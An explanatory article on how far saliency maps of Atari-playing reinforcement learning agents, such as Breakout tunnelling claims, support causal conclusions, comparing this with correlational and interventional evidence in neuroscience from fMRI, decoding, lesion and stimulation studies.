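# Testing whether saliency maps of reinforcement learning agents show what their actions depend on

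## What a saliency map of an agent is taken to show

A saliency map is a picture that scores each part of a neural network's input by how much it matters for the network's output, usually with stronger colour for higher scores. Researchers first made such maps for image classifiers, to check whether a network that labels a photograph "robin" responds to the bird or to the branch it sits on. They later made them for reinforcement learning agents, which are networks that learn by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Most of this work uses Atari 2600 games, where the agent's input is the same screen a human player sees.

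The best-known example comes from Breakout, in which a paddle at the bottom of the screen keeps a ball in play and the ball knocks bricks out of a wall near the top. Strong agents often open a gap at one side of the wall, called a "tunnel", through which the ball reaches the space above the bricks and quickly clears many of them. Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) suspect in *Toybox* that no other high-level strategy has been written about more. Zahavy, Ben-Zrihem and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, described an agent that carved a tunnel on the left and then kept the ball above the wall as long as it could. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made saliency videos of another Breakout agent in which the far left of the wall lit up and stayed lit for 70 frames. They concluded that the agent enters and exits a "tunneling mode" within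 a single frame. A reader could easily take this to show that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels, but whether the saliency map supports that claim is a question about what causes the agent's actions.

### The agent and its outputs

At each time step the agent receives an *observation*, here one or more frames of the screen, and chooses an *action*, such as moving the paddle left. Its *policy* is the rule that maps each observation to an action, or to a probability for each action. The game's full *state* includes information missing from the observation. For example, the program tracks the ball's direction and speed, which a single still frame does not show.

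Each brick earns points, and the *return* is the total reward the agent collects over an episode. Later rewards usually count for less. Greydanus and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so a point 100 steps away is worth about 0.37 of a point now. Zahavy and colleagues note that discounting makes tunnelling even more attractive, because it earns many points in quick succession.

Three further quantities describe how good a situation is. Suppose the ball is falling towards the left, and moving left leads to an average return of 12, staying put to 7 and moving right to 5. These numbers are the actions' *Q-values*. If the policy picks left 80% of the time and each of the others 10%, the *state value* is the weighted average of the Q-values, 10.8. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) defines the *advantage* of an action as its Q-value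 minus the state value, so moving left has an advantage of 1.2.

Each saliency map is made for one of an agent's outputs. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists methods that score pixels by their effect on the policy, the state value, the Q-values or the advantage. Greydanus and colleagues used an agent with two outputs, a policy and an estimate of the state value. They made a map for each by blurring one small region of the input at a time and measuring how much the output changed. They intended the policy map to show the information that the policy uses to select its action.

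The highlighted tunnel appeared in the value map. In this type of agent, the value estimate helps with training, but only the policy output determines the action during play. In the same paper, the policy map of the trained Breakout agent highlighted the ball and the paddle. Strictly speaking, then, the tunnel picture concerns the network's estimate of future points, not where it sends the ball.

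### From game state to action and back

An output *depends causally* on a feature if setting that feature to another value, while holding the rest fixed, changes the output. Setting a variable from outside is an *intervention*, which differs from observing what else happens when the variable takes a value on its own. The difference matters in Breakout because many features change together. By the time a tunnel opens, the score is higher, the wall is thinner and the game has gone on longer, so comparing frames with and without a tunnel compares all of these at once. Removing one column of bricks while leaving the ball, the paddle and the score unchanged comes much closer to testing the tunnel itself, although it also reduces the number of bricks.

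*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) draws the interaction between the game and the agent as a causal graph. The game's state consists of the positions of the ball and paddle, the remaining bricks and the score. A drawing routine turns the state into pixels, and the network turns the pixels into numbers that determine the action. The action changes the state, the game draws the next frame, and the cycle repeats. A behaviour that a viewer would recognise, such as digging a tunnel, takes many turns of this cycle.

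Blurring part of an image is an intervention, so a map made this way gives causal evidence, but only about how pixels affect the network's output. Blurring the ball on the screen leaves the game's state unchanged, and the map records how the output for that one frame shifted. Atrey and colleagues add that such an edit is inconsistent with how the game produces its images. The network was not trained on such frames, so its response to them may be a poor guide to how it treats ordinary ones.

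### Pixel claims, feature claims and strategy claims

A saliency map that highlights a tunnel through the bricks can prompt three different claims. A *pixel claim* is that an output changes when someone alters certain pixels in a stated way, for instance that the value estimate changes when a corner of the wall is blurred. A *feature claim* is that behaviour depends on an object or property of the game, such as a gap in the bricks. A *strategy claim* is that the agent has learned a particular representation and acts on it, for instance that it recognises an unfinished tunnel and aims the ball there. Viewers easily move from the pixel claim to the strategy claim because the same map is consistent with all three.

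The pixel claim can be true even when the feature claim is false. The pixels that show a gap also show how far the wall extends and how many bricks are missing, and they sit in a fixed corner of the screen. A network that responds to that corner whether or not it contains a gap could produce the same map. Something like this seems to have happened in the agent that Atrey and colleagues examined, since the salience pattern did not persist when they moved the tunnel.

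Even if the feature claim is true, the strategy claim may be false. An agent's value estimate may well rise when a gap opens, because gaps tend to precede points, without any change in how the agent moves the paddle. In *ToyBox*, Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018) tested directly whether agents aim for tunnels. They gave agents a board with a tunnel blocked by a single brick, and repeated this for every brick on the board. An agent that exploits tunnels should finish one quickly wherever it lies. Instead, the agents hit the ball to predictable places regardless of the bricks. One trained for 10 million steps favoured the right side of the screen, and one trained for 50 million favoured the centre column. Such an agent will eventually dig a tunnel without aiming for one, because its shots keep landing in the same place.

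In a 2019 paper on attention maps, which Atrey and colleagues quote, Nikulin and colleagues showed two Breakout agents with salience near the broken part of the wall. They suggested that one agent treats shooting through the tunnel as a good strategy, and speculated that the other has no concept of a tunnel and "simply strikes wherever it has managed to strike already". The maps alone are not enough to tell which description fits which agent.

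Dark regions are easy to misread in the same way. In Pong, Greydanus and colleagues found that at a typical moment their agent "attends to very little besides its own paddle", not even to the ball. They attributed this to the fixed, repeatable movements of the ball and opponent, and concluded that the agent had overfitted to its opponent. But their method blurs only the current frame, and this agent had a memory of earlier frames, in which the ball was sharp. The map therefore supports the pixel claim that blurring the ball in this frame hardly matters, but doesn't show that the agent could do without knowing where the ball is.

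### A survey of 46 claims

Atrey and colleagues examined how often researchers make these inferences and how often they check them. They searched papers that cited the original work on four types of saliency map, and found 46 claims about agents in 11 of the 90 papers they collected.

| Type of map | Claims about the agent's focus | Of these, claims that explain behaviour | Claims with further experiment |
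|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian (how steeply the output changes with each pixel) | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Perturbation (blurring a region) | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Object (masking a whole object) | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Attention (weights from a module inside the agent) | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 3 |

All 46 claims are based on the assumption that the agent is focusing on the salient area. Forty of them (87%) are also inferences from the map and the agent's play about what the agent must have learned. Three (7%) come with additional or more direct experimental evidence.

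Even those three differ in strength. One concerned Seaquest, a game in which a submarine must surface for air. Rupprecht and colleagues inferred from their visualisations that the agent had not understood the importance of low oxygen, then let it play several more games and saw that it mostly died of suffocation. This was useful further observation, but they did not change the oxygen level to see what the agent would do. The other two come from one paper by Annasamy and Sycara, who did intervene. They suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they placed an extra pellet next to a path it had followed in training. The agent did not collect the pellet and repeated its old moves. In Space Invaders, they inverted the triangular formation of ships, and the agent still shot from the left and failed to clear them.

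The percentages deserve some caution. Of the 46 claims listed in the appendix, 17 come from one paper, by Yang and colleagues, so one group's habits strongly affect the totals. Two of the 11 papers included some kind of check, which is a larger share than the 7% of claims but still a small minority. Sorting the claims also took judgement. The "tunneling mode" claim, for example, is counted as a statement about focus, but another reader might have counted it as an explanation. None of this changes the main result, that researchers routinely explained behaviour from maps and seldom tested the explanation.

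Some claims could not be tested as they are worded. Yang and colleagues wrote that an agent playing the racing game Enduro "celebrates in advance", because salience shifted from the cars to the counter when 13 cars remained to be passed. Atrey and colleagues single out a claim by Zahavy's group about Seaquest, a game in which a submarine has to rescue divers. The claim is that the agent notices a diver but has "misunderstood" it as an enemy and shoots. It is unclear what observation could show that a network had not misunderstood something. A similar claim, that the agent fires at a diver as often as it fires at an enemy in the same position, could be refuted.

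To push claims in that direction, Atrey and colleagues recommend a fixed pattern:

*concept set X is salient ⟹ the agent has learned representation R, resulting in behaviour B.*

For Breakout, X is the bricks, R is the ability to identify a partly complete tunnel, and B is moving the paddle to hit the ball towards it. The arrow marks an inference that needs testing, because the salience of X does not entail R or B. Separating the parts is useful because one can be true when another is false. An agent may hit the ball into the gap (B) without representing tunnels (R), and the bricks may be salient (X) in an agent that does neither.

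B still has to be measured as a number before anyone can say whether it went up or down. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, found that papers on explaining agents use "behavior" without a formal definition, and sometimes as a synonym for the policy. They propose to define a behaviour by a measure, a function that takes a policy and returns a number for how strongly the policy shows that behaviour. In the tunnel example, one could collect a fixed set of frames in which a gap is open and the ball is coming down, and average the probability that the policy gives to the paddle movement that would send the ball towards the gap. Comparing that number with the same average for frames without a gap would make "aims at tunnels" a falsifiable claim.

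### Practice since the survey

Saliency maps remain popular. Saulières, whose review covers papers up to 2024, counts them in 32 of the 54 works that explain an action by the importance of input features. Of 238 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, only 55 compare their explanations with those of another method, and only 55 include a user study. People also still read the maps in the old way. A caption in the review says that a Ms. Pac-Man agent "focused on" the character and the pills to its right in order to choose to move right, though the review elsewhere refers readers to Atrey and colleagues for a detailed analysis of such maps.

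According to a survey by Cheng and colleagues, researchers now commonly test an explanation's *faithfulness*, which is how well it matches what the network's output depends on. They remove the features the explanation marks as critical and measure how much the agent's performance drops. This is better than judging the maps by eye, but it mostly tests claims about pixels. Cheng and colleagues also note that methods of this kind tend to explain low-level features and not high-level decisions.

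Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) write in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that researchers typically make maps for a few isolated frames and interpret them by eye, a practice prone to "post-hoc storytelling". This is an informed judgement, since they still cite the 7% from 2019 for the rate of testing. Their own work is an example of better practice. They added up salience over whole objects in Breakout and found that about 60% of it fell on the bricks for agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, which learn Q-values, and about 20% for agents trained with A2C and PPO, which learn policies. When they recoloured the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost most of their score and the others were unaffected. Recolouring the score display or the wall hurt none of the agents.

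Tests on human readers have been rarer, and one recent result is discouraging. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) criticizes work in the field for routinely testing explanations without human participants, or asking participants only how well they feel they understand. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) used a question with a right answer. They trained Ms. Pac-Man agents on four different rewards: for eating dots, for eating energy pills and ghosts, for surviving, and for losing a life quickly. They showed one hundred participants explanations of single moments of play and asked which goal the agent was pursuing. Participants were right 22.5% of the time with saliency maps, where guessing would give 25%, and 53% of the time with short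 videos of the agent in similar situations.

Participants' errors with saliency maps also followed a pattern. For each of the four goals, the answer they chose most often was wrong, and they most often thought the agent that was trying to die was eating dots. They also could not tell when they were wrong, since their ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy. Towers and colleagues suggest that people assume a bright region matters to the agent for the same reason it would matter to them. Alternatively, a map of one moment may hold too little information about a long-term goal. The study covers only one type of map in one game, but many of the claims in the 2019 survey rest on the same kind of inference from the same kind of picture.

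In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) propose a more demanding test. They plan to break agents on purpose, have an AI coding agent repair them using one explanation method at a time, and score each method by how well the repaired agent performs. The baseline will be a coding agent with no explanation method. They have published the design but have not yet run the pilot.

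## Brain imaging and the limits of correlational evidence

Neuroscientists have worked with pictures similar to saliency maps for decades. A typical image from a study of reading or arithmetic shows a few coloured patches on a grey brain, but it doesn't establish that people need those regions in order to read or add. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers trying to explain neural networks face problems that neuroscientists have already had to confront.

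### What a brain scan measures

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks oxygen in the blood. When neurons become more active they use more oxygen, and the blood vessels respond by delivering more than the neurons need. *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* (Epp, Castrillón and colleagues, 2025) summarizes classic measurements in which the percentage increase in blood flow is two to four times the percentage increase in oxygen use. The surplus blood washes away haemoglobin that has given up its oxygen, which the scanner detects as a rise in the BOLD (blood-oxygenation-level-dependent) signal. An analyst compares the signal during a task with the signal during rest or an easier task, separately for each *voxel* (a small block of brain), and colours the voxels where the difference passes a statistical threshold.

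Researchers dispute how well the BOLD signal tracks neural activity. Epp and colleagues measured both BOLD and oxygen use in 40 people, and reported that the two changed in opposite directions in about 40% of the voxels that responded to a task. Goltermann, Huth and Büchel (2026), in *Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty*, attribute most of these opposing changes to noise in the estimates of oxygen use. A noisy estimate of a small change often has the wrong sign. The journal eLife called their case convincing, so the 40% figure is probably much too high. Some mismatch may remain, since *Task-evoked deactivations* (2026) reports that glucose use rose during a cognitive task in a few regions where BOLD stayed flat or fell.

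Even a perfect measure of neural activity would not show that a task depends on the active region. Bridgeford, Caffo and colleagues (2025), in *How causal perspectives can inform problems in computational neuroscience*, explain that if a condition is assigned at random, a simple comparison can support a causal claim about its effects. Because the experimenter decides when the task starts, an fMRI experiment can show that the task changes a region's activity. It doesn't show whether the person's performance depends on that activity, which the experimenter hasn't directly manipulated. The region might receive a copy of a signal that other regions act on, or respond to the effort of the task. To test whether the task depends on the region, researchers study people with damage there or disturb the region with stimulation.

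### Reverse inference

Researchers also reason backwards, from an active region to a mental process. One group scanned rats and found more activity in the striatum, a region associated with reward, during suckling than after a dose of cocaine. They concluded that "pup suckling is more rewarding than cocaine". Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, calls this *reverse inference*. Earlier studies found region Z active when people used process X; Z is active now; therefore X is in use now. As a deduction this is invalid, because Z may be active for other reasons. It can still be evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its strength. If A means that the region is active and C that the process is in use, then

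P(C given A) = P(A given C) × P(C) ÷ [P(A given C) × P(C) + P(A given not C) × P(not C)].

Suppose a brain region is active in 80% of tasks that use a process and in 40% of tasks that do not. If the process had a 50% chance of being in use before the scan, seeing activity raises that probability to 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5), or two thirds. If the process had only a 10% chance, the same activity raises it to just 18%.

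The *Bayes factor* measures the strength of the evidence. It is the number by which the evidence multiplies the odds, which here is 80% divided by 40%, or 2. If a region were active in only 20% of tasks that use the process, but in 2% of the others, the Bayes factor would be 10, and activity there would raise a probability of 50% to 91%. Selectivity therefore matters more than how reliably the region responds.

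Poldrack used a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons to estimate how strongly activity in Broca's area, a part of the left frontal lobe long associated with language, indicates that a task involves language. A cube 20 millimetres wide in this area was active in 166 of 869 comparisons that involved language (19%) and in 199 of 2,353 that did not (8%). This gives a Bayes factor of 2.3, which would raise the probability that a task involves language from 0.5 to 0.69. By a common convention, a factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence. The factor was 4.5 for a 4-millimetre cube and 1.7 for a 40-millimetre cube. These are rough estimates, because the database sorts tasks into broad categories such as "language" and may over-represent the kinds of study that researchers like to run.

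Poldrack accepts reverse inference as a way to find hypotheses, and notes that other evidence can make its conclusions more plausible. His example is a study of moral dilemmas by Greene and colleagues, who inferred from active brain regions that some dilemmas engage emotion more than others. They also found that people took longer to approve of actions such as pushing someone off a bridge to save several others, which is consistent with an emotional conflict. However, *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025) argues that these brain regions take part in many processes, so their activity is a very weak test of the theory.

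Inferring that an agent aims at tunnels because a saliency map highlights one has the same form. To judge how strong this inference is, we would need to know how often the same corner of the wall is highlighted in agents that do not aim at tunnels, and we cannot learn that from a map of a single agent.

### The dead salmon

Reverse inference also assumes that the region really was active. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2010), in *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, showed how easily an analysis can produce apparent activity from noise. They put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge what emotion each person was feeling. They compared the signal during the photographs with the signal at rest. With a threshold of p < 0.001 for each voxel and a minimum cluster of three voxels,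 they found an active cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column.

The problem was the number of tests. At that threshold, one voxel in a thousand will pass by chance when there is no effect, so about 130 would pass in a typical fMRI volume of 130,000 voxels. Two standard corrections account for this. One limits the chance of any false positive in the image, and the other limits the expected share of false positives among the results. With either correction, no active voxels remained in the salmon, even when Bennett and colleagues relaxed the limit from 5% to 25%.

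The salmon was a *negative control*, a case in which researchers know that the effect is absent, so anything the analysis finds must be an error. It tested the procedure and could not show how many published findings were false. But the uncorrected procedure was common. In 2008, 67 of 260 relevant papers in the journal *NeuroImage* reported results without correction, as did 33 of 42 posters at one conference session.

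This kind of test is a low bar, because it catches only errors that appear when there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the idea to neural networks. In one example, an uncorrected analysis of a language model with random weights found components that correlated with whether a film review was positive. A standard correction should remove those correlations, as it did in the salmon. But the paper also describes harder cases in which the false finding is too strong to be due to chance.

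### Circular analysis

Correcting for the number of tests does not help if researchers use the same data to choose a region and to measure the effect in it. This is called *circular analysis*, or "double dipping". Suppose an analyst has data from 1,000 voxels that contain only noise, picks the ten with the largest difference between task and rest, and reports the average difference in those ten. That average will be about 2.6 standard deviations above zero because the analyst chose the voxels for being high. In a second scan of the same person, their average would be around zero.

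The same problem can arise when researchers choose a time window instead of a region. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* (2022) quotes the methods section of a study of electrical brain signals: "Time windows were chosen after inspection of difference waves". That study disclosed the choice, but according to the paper, researchers more often alternate between looking at the data and testing them for months, until they lose track of which came first. The remedy is to choose the region or time window with one part of the data and test it with another. Bennett and colleagues note that a lenient threshold is acceptable in the first half of such a split, because the second half provides an independent test.

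It is easy to make the same mistake with saliency videos. Suppose someone watches thousands of frames, picks the 70 in which the saliency map highlights a tunnel, and presents them as evidence of a tunnel strategy. They have used the same frames to form the idea and to support it. Writing down the prediction and then testing it on new episodes would remove the circularity, but would still not show what causes the agent's behaviour.

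Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, uses "circular" more broadly, for studies that present a consequence of known facts as a new discovery. He estimates that this problem has affected more than 3,000 studies in his field over a decade. He recommends building the known facts into a benchmark model and testing whether the proposed discovery explains anything further.

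### Information that is present and information that is used

Since the early 2000s, many neuroscientists have shifted from asking which brain regions are active to asking what information the activity contains. They train a *decoder* to tell from brain activity whether a person was looking at, say, a cat or a dog. The decoder is often a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of voxel values. If it succeeds on data it was not trained on, the activity must contain information that distinguishes the two pictures.

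Even if a decoder can tell from brain activity whether a person is looking at a cat or a dog, the brain may not use this information to recognize cats. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, point out that one picture of a cat and one picture of a dog produce different patterns even in the retina, so a decoder could tell them apart there. A better test is to train the decoder on pictures of some cats and dogs and test it on pictures of others. Success would show that the activity distinguishes the categories as well as the particular images, though the rest of the brain still might not use that difference.

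Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe a case in which researchers could decode an object's category from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorized the object. Because prediction is still correlational, Hu and colleagues recommend removing or changing the information and checking whether later activity or behaviour changes as expected. Similarly, being able to decode the ball's position from the activity inside an agent's network does not show that the position affects the agent's moves.

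### A channel with no signal

With decoding, the worry is that information may be present without being used. The reverse also happens: an output can depend on an input that, taken alone, contains no information about the thing of interest. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give a very simple example. Two sensors record brain activity. Channel 1 picks up the signal of interest, *s*, plus a strong disturbance, *d*, such as the heartbeat. Channel 2 picks up only the disturbance:

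x₁ = s + d
x₂ = d

The best decoder subtracts channel 2 from channel 1, since x₁ − x₂ = s, so its weights are 1 and −1, equal in size. Suppose *s* is 1 when a person sees a face and 0 otherwise. On one trial there is a face and the disturbance is 7, so the channels are at 8 and 7. On the next there is no face and the disturbance is 8, so both channels are at 8. Channel 1 has the same value on both trials, and only the difference between the channels, 1 on the first trial and 0 on the second, shows whether there was a face.

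The decoder's output causally depends on channel 2, because raising x₂ by 1 while holding x₁ fixed lowers the output by 1. A saliency map based on how steeply the output changes would correctly colour both channels equally. But channel 2 is useful only because it helps remove noise from channel 1, so someone who recorded channel 2 alone, for however long, would learn nothing about when the person saw a face.

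An intervention can therefore prove that an agent's output depends on a feature without showing that the feature carries information that matters for the task. Some Breakout agents lost most of their score when Beylier and colleagues recoloured the bricks, so their play depended on how the bricks looked. But this doesn't show that the bricks gave information they needed to decide where to move the paddle. Evidence of dependence is enough for someone who wants to know what will break the agent, but not for someone who wants to know what it has learned about the game.

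A large weight also doesn't show that a channel carries information about the correct answer. In a second simulated example from Haufe and colleagues, channel 1 alone correlates with the correct answer at 0.83, while channel 2, which is just noise, correlates at 0.04. The best combination of the two correlates at 0.92 and gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. Conversely, Kriegeskorte and Douglas note that when two voxels are about equally informative, a decoder may give weight to one and neglect the other. Haufe and colleagues imagine a surgeon who relies on such weights to decide where to cut, and who could remove harmless tissue and miss the tissue that needed to be removed.

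For linear decoders, their remedy is to measure how strongly each channel varies together with the decoder's output. In the first example, channel 1 varies with *s* and channel 2 does not, so the weights 1 and −1 become 1 and 0. The corrected numbers show where the signal appears, but they no longer show what the decoder depends on.

### Which causal readings are allowed

In *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) worked out general rules for what such analyses can show about causes. An *encoding model* predicts brain activity from the experimental condition, and a feature of the activity is relevant in such a model if it varies with the condition. A *decoding model* predicts the condition from the activity, and a feature is relevant in such a model if removing it while keeping all the others makes the prediction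 worse. The causal conclusions also depend on whether the condition is a stimulus that comes before the activity or a response, such as a hand movement, that comes after it.

| The feature is relevant in | Stimulus, then brain activity | Brain activity, then response |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | Effect of the stimulus | Inconclusive |
| Not encoding | Not an effect of the stimulus | Not a cause of the response |
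| Decoding | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Not decoding | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Both | Effect, direct or indirect | Inconclusive |
| Encoding only | Indirect effect | Not a direct cause |
| Decoding only | Not an effect, but provides context | Not a cause, but provides context |
| Neither | Neither an effect nor context | Neither a cause nor context |

Haufe's channel 2 belongs in the "decoding only" row because it does not respond to the stimulus but provides context that makes channel 1 easier to interpret. A feature that is irrelevant in decoding may still be an effect of the stimulus. For example, if the stimulus changes region 1, and region 1 changes region 2, then region 2 responds to the stimulus but adds nothing for a decoder that already has region 1.

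Only an encoding model with a stimulus supports clear conclusions in both directions, because the experimenter can randomize the stimulus and so rule out a common cause. When the response comes last, a common cause is always possible. Weichwald and colleagues quote a review that claimed the amygdala improves memory by acting on the hippocampus, citing a correlation between activity in the two regions. The same correlation would appear if the hippocampus drove both the amygdala and memory. The data could rule out some explanations, such as a direct effect of the amygdala on memory, but could not confirm the proposed one without further assumptions.

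They applied the rules to recordings of electrical brain activity from 17 people who were told either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. All six signal components they studied varied with the instruction, so the instruction affected them all. Only two, from areas that handle movement and vision, were relevant in decoding. They concluded that the instruction directly affected at least one of those two and affected the other four only indirectly.

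This goes further than either model could alone, but the conclusion about the other four components rests on the lack of a significant result. Weichwald and colleagues treated a component as irrelevant if its p-value was above 0.10, and one of the four had a p-value of 0.126, so more data might well change its classification. "Direct" also means direct relative to the six components they measured, since an unmeasured region could lie in between. The rules also assume that separate causal influences do not cancel each other out exactly, which is usually reasonable but can't be proved with any amount of recorded data.

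## Lesions and stimulation as causal evidence in neuroscience

Researchers can test whether behaviour depends on a brain region by destroying the tissue, temporarily silencing it, or stimulating it with an electric current. These interventions give different kinds of evidence, all of it less direct than it seems.

### What each intervention can establish

A *lesion* is lasting damage to part of the brain, caused by a stroke, for example, or by an experimenter using a toxin that kills neurons. If an animal can no longer do a task after losing a region, the region was *necessary* for the task, at least in that animal under those conditions. If the animal can still do the task, the intact brain may have used the region anyway, because other parts may have taken over after the damage.

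A *temporary inactivation* silences tissue without destroying it. Researchers often use muscimol, a drug that suppresses neurons near the injection but spares nerve fibres passing through. They can then compare the same animal with the region active and with it silenced, and the brain has less time to reorganise than after a lesion.

*Stimulation* adds activity. If a current in one region pushes behaviour in a predicted direction, then changing that region's activity is *sufficient* to change the behaviour while the rest of the brain works as usual. The region could hardly produce the behaviour alone, though, and the result doesn't show that the region is necessary. *Methods matter*, a primer on these techniques, gives the example of the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, two structures that control eye movements. Stimulating either one makes the eyes jump, but an animal that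 permanently loses only one has trouble only briefly, while an animal that loses both has lasting trouble.

A deficit on a single task is hard to interpret. Suppose a patient with damage to region A reads badly but recognises faces normally. Region A may serve reading, or reading may be the harder test, which damage anywhere would affect first. Suppose a second patient, with damage to region B, recognises faces badly but reads normally. A difference in difficulty between the tests can't explain both patients. This pattern, called a *double dissociation*, is much better evidence that the two regions contribute different things, though it doesn't show what those contributions are.

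### Stimulating neurons that respond to motion

One of the clearest successes of lesion and stimulation experiments comes from area MT of the monkey's visual cortex, where more than 90% of neurons respond selectively to a direction of motion. Neighbouring neurons prefer similar directions, so a fine electrode can reach a cluster that mostly prefers, for example, upward motion. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes lesion, recording and stimulation experiments that all used the same task. A monkey watched a patch of dots in which some percentage moved together and the rest jumped about at random, then reported the direction of motion by looking at one of two lights.

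After a small lesion in MT, a monkey needed three to eight times as many dots moving together to judge their direction. The deficit appeared only on the side of the visual field that the damaged area served. The monkey could still judge the orientation of faint stripes on that side as well as before, so it was neither blind there nor unwilling to work. But Newsome and colleagues point out that MT might merely supply steady excitation to another area that carries the direction signals.

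Salzman, Britten and Newsome tested this with stimulation. While the monkey watched the dots, they passed a current of 10 microamps, at 200 pulses per second, through an electrode in MT. They stimulated on a random half of the trials so that the monkey could not anticipate it. If MT only provides general excitation, the extra activity should not favour one direction. If the monkey uses activity in MT to judge the direction of motion, its choices should shift towards the direction the stimulated neurons prefer.

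The experiment covered 62 sites in three monkeys. The current changed the monkey's choices significantly at 30 sites, and at 29 of these the shift was towards the preferred direction. If shifts in either direction had been equally likely, the chance of at least 29 out of 30 going in the preferred direction would be about 1 in 35 million. Some shifts were large. The current had the same effect as making another 7.7% of the dots move in the preferred direction in one experiment, and another 20.1% in a second. For comparison, in one recording session a monkey needed 6.1% of the dots to move together to be right 82% of the time.

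In one case, two sites a quarter of a millimetre apart preferred opposite directions, and stimulating them biased the monkey's choices in opposite directions. The effect shrank or vanished when the dots appeared in a part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons did not cover. The preferred direction varied widely between sites, and the positions of the lights varied with it, so the current probably did not just trigger a particular eye movement.

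Stimulation had no significant effect at about half the sites, even though the researchers had matched the dots to the neurons to maximize the chance of finding one. Newsome and colleagues do not conclude that all perception of motion relies on MT. Only the lesions show that performance on this task suffers without MT, and only the stimulation shows that the monkey uses the direction its MT neurons signal.

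### A strong correlate that monkeys can do without

In monkeys doing this task, some neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) also track the decision. Their firing gradually rises or falls as evidence for one choice builds up, and it changes faster when the motion is stronger. This looks like the process of deciding, and many researchers took it to be that process.

Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, compared LIP with MT. They first measured *choice probability*, which is how well a neuron's firing predicts the monkey's choice when the stimulus stays the same (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). It averaged 0.70 in LIP and only 0.54 in MT, so correlation alone would have suggested that LIP was the more important area.

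They then silenced each area with muscimol in two monkeys. In six sessions with MT silenced, sensitivity to motion fell by 68.5%. In 21 sessions with LIP silenced, it fell by 3.7%, which was not statistically significant, and the monkeys showed no measurable bias towards either side.

A null result like this means little without evidence that the intervention worked. Katz and colleagues placed electrodes a millimetre from the injection and confirmed in every session that the drug had silenced the neurons. They also gave the monkeys a second task, in which two targets flashed and the animal could look at either. With LIP silenced, the monkeys chose the target on the affected side about 9% less often. This was a positive control, showing that the drug could change behaviour. Silencing LIP thus altered free choices but not judgements of motion, which is part of a double dissociation. Completing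 it would require showing that silencing MT alters judgements of motion but not free choices.

LIP may only receive a copy of a decision made elsewhere. *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons may be misrepresented* raises this possibility for choice probabilities in general. Katz and colleagues also mention feedback, but they allow that LIP may contribute to decisions alongside other areas that can support them without it.

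Later work supports the second possibility. Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, mapped the relevant neurons in four monkeys and silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue. In the first hundred trials, all four monkeys chose the affected side less often. This bias then faded and had nearly gone by the 500th trial, although the neurons remained silent. The bias was also weaker in later sessions in the three monkeys that received muscimol. In the fourth, which received a different treatment, a higher dose produced a larger bias.

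The two groups explain the 2016 result differently. Katz and colleagues had looked for signs of compensation and found none, and a larger dose of the drug did not have a larger effect, so they thought they had probably reached a ceiling. Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the earlier injections missed many of the relevant neurons, and that the neurons around the silenced patch took over quickly. The tasks also differed, so this may not fully explain the discrepancy. On the present evidence, LIP normally contributes to such decisions, but the brain can soon do without it; as Jeurissen and colleagues write, "causation does not imply necessity". Either way, the strength of a correlation in the 2016 study was a poor guide to the size of the causal effect.

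Compensation can also happen without learning. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers briefly silenced a brain area that prepares movements in mice. When they silenced it in one half of the brain, its activity soon returned to the pattern it would otherwise have had, with help from the other half. When they silenced both halves, the activity did not recover in time for the movement. Similarly, when researchers remove attention heads from an artificial network, later components can partly make up for the loss.

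### Silencing one region can disturb another

Compensation hides a real contribution. The opposite error is to credit a region with work that another region does.

Temporarily silencing a brain region can disrupt a behavior that an animal can perform without that region. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) shows this in zebra finches, which learn a courtship song and repeat it almost unchanged. The researchers injected muscimol into a region called Nif in five birds. The birds were singing again within about 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the babbling of young birds. When the researchers permanently destroyed Nif in five birds, the birds resumed singing two days later with songs much like their old ones. They had not sung in the meantime, so they could not have relearned the song through practice.

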